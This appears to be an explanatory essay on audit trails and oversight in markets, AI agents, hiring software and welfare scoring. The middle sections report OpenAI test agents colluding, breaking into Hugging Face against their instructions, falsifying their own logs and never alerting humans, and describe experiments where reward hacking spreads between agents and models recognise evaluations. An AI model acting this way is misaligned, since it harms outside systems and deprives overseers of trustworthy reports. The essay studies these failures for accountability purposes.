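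The CAT would still not contain the main evidence about the flash crash, because it covers shares and options, and the E-mini is a future. It would include neither the mutual fund company's selling program nor Sarao's fake orders. Regulators would also need the futures exchange's records, as they did in 2010, but they could reconstruct the second half of the crash, in shares, much faster.

The CAT is also closed to the public. Staff at the SEC and at the exchanges and associations that police their own members can search it, but they need a specific regulatory purpose to look into one customer's trading. By contrast, anyone can download the EU's moderation database, but it leaves out the posts. An investor who sold shares for a fraction of their value can't use the CAT to find out why. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a rival could use the data to copy a firm's strategy, but it means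 the public has to trust that regulators are examining the records.

Even regulators now have less information about who is trading than they did. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report the names, addresses and birth years of American customers, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the personal details they had already collected. A regulator who spots a suspicious pattern must now ask the brokers who made the trades. This protects the privacy of millions of innocent investors but somewhat delays the identification of wrongdoers.

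Paying for the audit trail has caused as much trouble as privacy. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for sharing the costs among exchanges and brokers, and industry groups have challenged its replacement. The SEC (2026) approved further savings in March 2026, and the audit trail's budget for that year is about $156 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, writes in Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT* that the costs, governance and funding still need work.

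On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Twenty-nine exchanges and associations now run it jointly. Under the proposal the SEC would own and operate it, Congress would fund it, and firms would keep reporting much the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The change would make oversight more clearly independent of the exchanges, which now help govern a log of their own conduct. It would also let a future Congress weaken the log by cutting its budget.

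### Stopping first and explaining later

A five-second trading pause at 2:45 pm helped to end the flash crash before anyone understood it. The exchange's software triggered the pause when it detected that the next trades could push the price too far too fast, which required no information about who was selling or why. The pause gave people and programs time to place new orders to buy.

In 2010, American share markets already had a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after a sharp price move, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow and was never triggered. Regulators have since added much tighter limits for individual shares, called Limit Up/Limit Down. The shares of a large company can normally trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate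 rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and exchanges used it four times in March 2020.

Circuit breakers also need to account for how securities depend on each other. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual securities stopped trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the halts hit exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Traders value a fund using the prices of the shares it owns, so when some of those shares weren't trading either, fewer firms were willing to buy the fund, and its price could fall further. Each halt made sense for the security concerned, but together the halts probably worsened the disruption that morning.

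Pre-trade checks act earlier still, before an order reaches an exchange. Since 2011 American brokers have had to screen every order automatically and block any that exceeds set limits on size, price or credit. These checks catch typing errors, such as a billion entered instead of a million. They would probably not have stopped the sale in 2010, because the program sent its 75,000 contracts to the market in small, unremarkable pieces. A limit written into the program, such as an instruction to stop if the price had dropped 2%, would have been more effective.

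The checks also have to be in place. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, which even a perfect log would not have prevented. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

But regulators can't hold anyone to account with a circuit breaker alone. After a halt, investors still don't know whether a panic, a bug or a spoofer caused the fall, and regulators need the trading log to find out. The log records what a program did but not why it did it.

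### 1,200 agents and three investigators

Logs from AI agents seem to fill that gap. An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, using software tools. It usually writes out its reasoning as it goes, so a log of its work contains apparent motives as well as actions. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators tested how useful such logs are.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they began working together on ways to cheat. Around 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their instructions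 were to use only the intended method, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. The data they eventually received included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

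Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 80 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model do most of the reading, search for patterns and pick out passages. They checked as many of these patterns and passages as they could.

This was the only feasible way to do the work in six days, but the choice of assistant was awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had. The model did make ordinary mistakes, overlooking a large amount of data when preparing one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about,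 and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's conduct was deceptive.

The human investigators made mistakes too. They first took a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages for the name of a project stage. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name.

How the records were selected mattered as much as how many there were. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents did not take part. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some duplicates, from agents that had used the message board at all. METR tested this set by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether the set included the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the set covered slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

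Some of the agents had also falsified their own logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the recorded actions or results were partly false. The agents did this because they expected a scoring program to read the transcripts and disqualify cheats, although OpenAI was not running any such check. The false entries that METR found were small and obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would be harder to spot. In the stock market, a broker would struggle to hide an order from the CAT because the exchange reports it too. Logs of AI agents need a similar second source, or at least storage that the agents can't reach.

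Part of the history was missing. Agents had been leaving each other messages in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the old messages, and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### What the agents' reasoning could show

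METR had the model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In 97 of them, it detected an interest in how the evaluation was scored, and in 89, an interest in solutions or other agents' work. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked rather than steal the answers. That is plausible, but the two motives overlap heavily, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

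They had stronger evidence about what the agents failed to do. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. At least one agent refused to take part. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The reason an agent writes down is not necessarily the cause of what it does. METR could have tested this by running the same model again without its peers' messages to see whether it still attacked, but OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how OpenAI planned to fix them.

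OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, apart from the cuts it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. One reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate and may need it again, while air-crash investigators don't need an airline's permission.

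METR published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. It was more than three times as fast as the regulators were in 2010, but it answered narrower questions. A full inquiry into the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI published its own account, which METR did not check. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A court can compel OpenAI to produce evidence, which METR could not do.

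### Testing agents alone and together

It was also unclear from the logs how much the agents had led each other to misbehave. Over 90% of those already active on the message board joined the attack. This could be contagion, but the board may also have gathered agents that would have misbehaved anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

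An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its answer was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to write code aimed at the test and to report the problem if they could not finish, so any agent that passed the faulty test had cheated. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

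The main results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

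A company that tested this model by itself would have estimated its cheating rate at about one in 14. In a team where one cheat had got through, nearly every agent that saw it went on to cheat. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, much as the 9% rule was the same in calm and falling markets.

Working in a team doesn't by itself explain the difference. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, and Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents in a team without it cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. Testing a single agent can therefore reveal part of the danger, as long as the test includes everything the agent will read in actual use.

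Vaid thinks agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Another possibility is that agents simply learn how to cheat from the record. Both probably play a part. The label made a large difference when the code was identical, which suggests that agents took acceptance as permission, but many also copied cheats marked as rejected.

The results varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid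 planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A company therefore can't use these percentages to predict how often its own agents will misbehave.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record showed no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

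These experiments show a risk of keeping logs that agents can read. Traders covered by the CAT cannot read it, but Vaid's agents could all read the shared record, and other agents learned to cheat from cheats that a reviewer had already caught and rejected. Vaid proposes that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also stop the spread, but this is untested. An operator that tried it would need to keep a complete copy elsewhere for investigators.

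## Independent audits of hiring software in New York and a welfare model in Amsterdam

METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only because the company gave it access. New York City has tried to make outside scrutiny a routine requirement. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

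### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion, but only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's regulations, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, define this narrowly as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

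If a hotel chain choosing a receptionist gives a program's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a reference 30% each, the law applies. It would not apply if the chain weighted all three equally, because no criterion would outweigh the others, even though the same program would be scoring the same people. Outsiders can't see the weights, so the employer effectively decides whether the law covers it.

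A covered employer has three duties. It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, comparing results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. And at least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualities it assesses. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. The law does not entitle rejected applicants to learn their score or the reason for it.

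### The impact ratio

The main number in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a program screens 200 women and 200 men and selects 40 women and 60 men for interviews, the selection rates are 20% and 30%. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The program in the example fails this test with a ratio of 0.67, but Local Law 144 allows the employer to publish that figure and keep using the program. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that a bad result does not oblige an employer to do anything, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *Between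 Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting regime as one that established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms.

The ratio is also easy to misread when there are few applicants. If 50 women and 50 men applied, the same rates would mean that 10 women and 15 men got through. Three more successful women would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.87, so a small employer can pass or fail by luck.

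Some programs score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above it, the two rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and those are 5 women and 15 men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

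The ratio also doesn't measure whether the program picks good employees, so random scores would do very well on it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that some audits had used a random number generator to produce scores for fake applicants. The city allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and sets no standard for it.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

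In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the published audits. The students acted as job seekers, searching each company's website and its pages on two job sites for up to half an hour. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

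The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a visible report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might give it slightly too little weight for the law to apply, or might send its notices by email. It might also be ignoring the law, or have put the report where nobody would find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this condition, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

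The published reports looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in practice, if not in law, employers choose whether to publish, and publishing a bad ratio helps anyone who wants to sue them. The largest possible fine for one continuous violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a company to risk the fine. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not respond when the researchers asked about it.

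Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months building a larger collection, which reached 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They had to save copies because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is much less encouraging than the earlier figure, but the two are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

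Missing information was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, of most applicants. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose a program selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If those 40 were all women and the program rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 140 and the ratio to 0.64. If it selected them all, women would have a higher selection rate than men. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that reported the necessary numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for the missing applicants, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure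 was 28%.

Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. This makes sense for a small firm, but readers then can't tell how the firm's own applicants fared. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer and two other employers, all for tools sold by the vendor HireVue, appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. The audits also varied in how they calculated impact ratios. An impact ratio compares a group with the most successful group, so it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

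Some auditors have noticed these problems themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for a firm that built software to produce Local Law 144 audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), lists the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the things that other cities should do differently.

### Two complaints in two years

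DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find violations. Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. This may be partly because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the software, but a person whose employer has illegally failed to send a notice has no way of learning that any software was involved.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had called the city's helpline with made-up complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

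DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not asked the city's technology office for help with the technical parts, though it could have.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of looking for violations without one, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. DCWP said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that waits for complaints, from people who can't know they have one, would see no such evidence either way. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these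 audits and has an interest in stronger enforcement.)

The agency has since gained more money, more staff, a research and analytics division and, under a new mayor, a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to prepare for more aggressive investigations and suggests, among other steps, that they list their automated hiring tools. In a speech shortly before the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI, in October 2026, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The Council has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, and a bill introduced in May would create a city AI office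 with a complaints portal.

More staff could find employers that hadn't published a required audit, but they couldn't use Local Law 144 to stop an employer from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.67, because the law doesn't forbid such tools.

### A welfare model that the city dropped

Amsterdam examined a welfare algorithm much more thoroughly, then decided not to use it. In 2025 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the case. The city had given the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, which governments very rarely do for software of this kind.

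The model, called Smart Check, was supposed to decide which applications for welfare benefits deserved an investigation. Caseworkers were already making these decisions, and the city thought they were investigating too many people who had done nothing wrong. An investigation is unpleasant even for someone who is cleared, since officials can demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced.

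Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets, whether they had received benefits before and how many addresses they had on file. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each fact and adds the contributions together. Someone with the model can therefore see how much a second address raised an applicant's score, which nobody could do with the neural networks that rank posts on X.

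The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In their tests, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. This was probably because past investigators had not chosen cases at random, so the model learned their selection habits along with any real signs of error.

To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Suppose, to simplify, that the records contain 100 investigations of foreign nationals, 60 of which found a problem, and 100 of Dutch nationals, 40 of which did. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have 50 problem cases. With a matching adjustment to the cases where investigators found nothing, the data no longer give the model a basis for associating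 foreign nationality, or anything that goes with it, with wrongdoing. This worked in Amsterdam, at least on paper. The journalists' own analysis confirmed that the reweighted model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch people.

The city then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. The model was biased again, but in a different way, and now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. Smart Check was also no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved an investigation. The city could have adjusted the weights again, but it had no particular reason to expect the next version to do better on new applicants. It ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000.

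Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits and their advocates, had opposed the project before the pilot began. Its members did not want the city to use software to look for reasons to suspect people who were already in a precarious position, and a better bias score was not their main demand. An auditor can't settle their objection with measurements, and the city went ahead with the pilot anyway.

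Amsterdam's tests were better than New York's in two ways. They counted people wrongly flagged, whereas New York's impact ratio counts only who gets through and ignores whether they should have. Amsterdam also treated a bad result as a reason to stop. The city deserves credit for that, but nothing forced it to stop. The journalists published their findings more than a year after the model was gone, so they checked the city's account of its decision but did not cause the decision. If the city had wanted to keep Smart Check, it could have refused to give them the model, or reported the test on historical data and left out the pilot.

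### What a sample can show

Both cases involved a few thousand records. A large platform or a national benefits system may make millions of decisions, but the total hardly affects how much an auditor can learn by checking 3,000 of them.

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 decisions at random, examines each one properly and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 3,000, which is practically zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%, a figure that can be estimated by dividing 3 by the sample size. The calculation does not involve the total number of decisions, so the result is the same for a million as for a billion.

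But a sample of 3,000 decisions with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 people wrongly refused in a million decisions, or a million in a billion. As with the spam filter, the auditor still doesn't know which decisions were wrong.

Errors often fall mainly on a small group, which makes a random sample much less informative than it looks. If 1% of applicants are refugees, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Thirty correct decisions show only that the error rate for refugees is below about 10%. A system that wrongly refused one refugee in twenty would still produce no errors in a sample of 30 about one time in five. The auditor can solve this by deliberately sampling 3,000 refugees, but only after identifying refugees as a group to check. New York's rules, by contrast, let auditors leave any group that makes up less than 2% of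 the data out of the impact ratios. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

The other complication is that software tends to make mistakes in bunches. Suppose a benefits office processes claims in batches of 100, and a bad data file can spoil much of a batch. If the office gives the auditor 30 complete batches, the auditor has 3,000 cases, but the second case in a batch partly repeats the information in the first. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if cases in the same batch are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The sample shrinks by a factor of

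1 + (batch size − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and 3,000 ÷ 10.9 is about 275. The auditor therefore learns about as much from the 3,000 files as from 275 independent ones.

| What the auditor examined, finding no errors | Worth how many separate cases | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cases drawn separately | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 in a million decisions |
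| 30 complete batches of 100 | 275 | 1.1% | 11,000 in a million decisions |
| The 30 cases from a group that forms 1% of applicants | 30 | 9.5% | 950 among the group's 10,000 decisions |

Auditors can easily avoid the problem with batches by picking cases from all over the system instead of accepting whole batches. In a sample of 3,000 cases picked this way, very few will share a batch, so the audit loses almost no information. This is one reason it matters who draws the sample. An operator may, in good faith, hand over last March's files because they were easiest to find, but the auditor will then learn mostly about last March.

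All of this assumes that the auditor can recognise an error. A trained person can work out the right answer for a benefit with clear rules. But nobody knows whether a rejected job candidate would have been good at the job, which is partly why New York's auditors compare groups instead of counting mistakes.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In New York the employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The regulations bar auditors who helped to develop or sell the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either, which evidently doesn't include the audit fee. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so anyone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" can do the audit. Three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers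 found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

This could mean that the auditor's clients have good tools, that they don't publish failed audits, or that an auditor soon loses its clients if it fails their tools. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests taking the last possibility seriously. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a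 factory met the limit, and their factories went on to pollute less.

As far as the research on Local Law 144 shows, no city has tried this for hiring software, but it would not be difficult to organise. Employers could pay into a fund, DCWP could assign auditors from a list, and a second auditor could repeat one audit in twenty. This would cost more than the present system, and the city would have to decide who is competent to be on the list.

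Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform still chooses its auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't serve for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor assesses whether the platform is meeting its obligations under the Act, which is a broader but vaguer standard than New York's single ratio, and must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

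The biggest difference from New York, where the auditor's table goes on the employer's website, is what happens after the audit. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so and explain what it will do instead. It must send the reports to the European Commission, which can investigate and impose fines, and publish a version with confidential parts removed. In Bovens's terms, the auditor supplies an account to a forum, the Commission, that has real powers.

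### What the auditor can examine

The rules for Local Law 144 also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. In practice, the employer and its auditor usually can't see the model or its training data because the vendor owns them, so the auditor works from a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes.

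The auditor can calculate from a spreadsheet that women passed the screening two-thirds as often as men, but can't tell from it why. The program may penalise gaps in employment, or fewer of the women who applied for this job may have had the required licence.

An outsider who can send applications to the program can test it without access to the model by submitting the same CV twice with one detail changed. If the version with a two-year gap scores 12 points lower, the gap caused the difference. The company doesn't need to cooperate if the program is open to the public, but hiring software usually isn't, and a company may block someone who submits a thousand invented CVs. The auditor also has to guess which details to vary. Invented applicants also don't show how many real people have two-year gaps, or how many of those people are women.

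An auditor with access to the model can run millions of such comparisons in an afternoon. The journalists in Amsterdam could invent a welfare applicant, change one fact at a time and see how the score responded. Because they also had data on real applicants, they could check whom the model had wrongly flagged. This was what mattered to the people concerned, and tests on invented applicants could not have revealed it. They could also compare versions of the model to confirm that the reweighting had done what the city said.

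Giving auditors full access raises the same concerns about privacy and copying as publication does, but requiring them to keep what they see confidential addresses many of these concerns. It is harder to make sure that the model they receive is the one that makes the decisions.

### Systems that behave differently under audit

The crudest way for a company to pass an audit without changing its software is to choose flattering data. The New York rules allow an employer to limit the records to a particular period or region if it explains why. An employer could calculate the ratio for each of the last eight quarters and submit the best one, and the figure would be accurate for that quarter. Gerchick and colleagues cite other researchers' term for this, "discrimination-hacking".

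A company can also have its software treat an auditor's test applications differently from real ones. Suppose a program selects 20% of real female applicants and 30% of real male applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If it can recognise the test applications, perhaps because they all arrive from one account, it can raise the women's rate to 28% for those applications alone, and the auditor will calculate a ratio of 0.93.

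*Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows when an auditor can catch a program that changes its answers to look fair. Such changes must make some answers worse. The program might, for example, accept test applicants who plainly lack the qualifications. An auditor who already knows the right answers for some cases can notice that too many are wrong. This fails if the auditor relies on a public dataset, because the company can use the same data to prepare answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor therefore needs cases that the company has never seen. Even then, the company can hide some unfairness among the program's ordinary mistakes, and it can hide more when the program is less accurate.

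An audit of a system built on a large language model can be misleading even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test prompts and records of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study did not measure whether models behaved better when they recognised a test. Still, an auditor who sends a language model a hundred neat CVs that differ only in the applicant's name should not assume that the model will treat them like real applications.

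Remote attestation is a technical safeguard in which a special processor certifies which software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for agencies that use AI to help assess research grant applications. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the model and the scoring instructions, a long number that changes if anyone alters either. It then signs a record linking that fingerprint to the application and the resulting score. An auditor who has approved a model can later check that it scored a particular applicant, without the agency revealing how the model works. This would make it much harder for an agency to show the auditor one model and use another.

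Bicakci cautions that attestation does not prove that an evaluation was fair or correct. A biased model can be fingerprinted like any other. Attestation also would not expose a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because its fingerprint would stay the same. The auditor also has to trust the company that made the processor. Mathematical proofs could in principle replace that trust, but they still take far too much computing power for large language models.

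A simpler check works for any system that always gives the same output for the same input. The auditor takes 3,000 past decisions, runs the original applications through the model the company has supplied, and compares the results with what the applicants were told. If all 3,000 match, the arithmetic above puts the rate of mismatches below about 0.1%. The check uses real cases decided before the audit was announced, when the company had no reason yet to adjust the system for it. It depends on the company keeping honest records of those decisions, but applicants have their own rejection letters and can pool them, as some Uber drivers have done with data about their work.

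## Explaining a refusal of credit in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

An audit can show how often a scoring system refuses the wrong people, but a person who has been refused wants to know the reason for their own refusal. An Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, asked for an explanation after a mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated assessment by a credit bureau, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her not creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in her case on what a company must explain about an automated decision.

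### A court victory without an explanation

CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The bureau went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled on 23 October 2019 that the bureau had broken the law. The bureau had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, but nobody could work out from this how it had arrived at the score.

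The ruling became final, but the bureau told CK nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the bureau had already done enough. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to decide exactly what the bureau must tell her and appointed an expert to help.

The little information CK had received also appeared to be untrue. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the opinion that advised the CJEU before it ruled, Richard de la Tour (2024) reports that the bureau's information gave her a particularly high rating, while the profile it had generated gave her no creditworthiness at all. CK could see the contradiction because the phone company had refused her. Someone who received a false explanation consistent with the refusal would have no such reason to doubt it.

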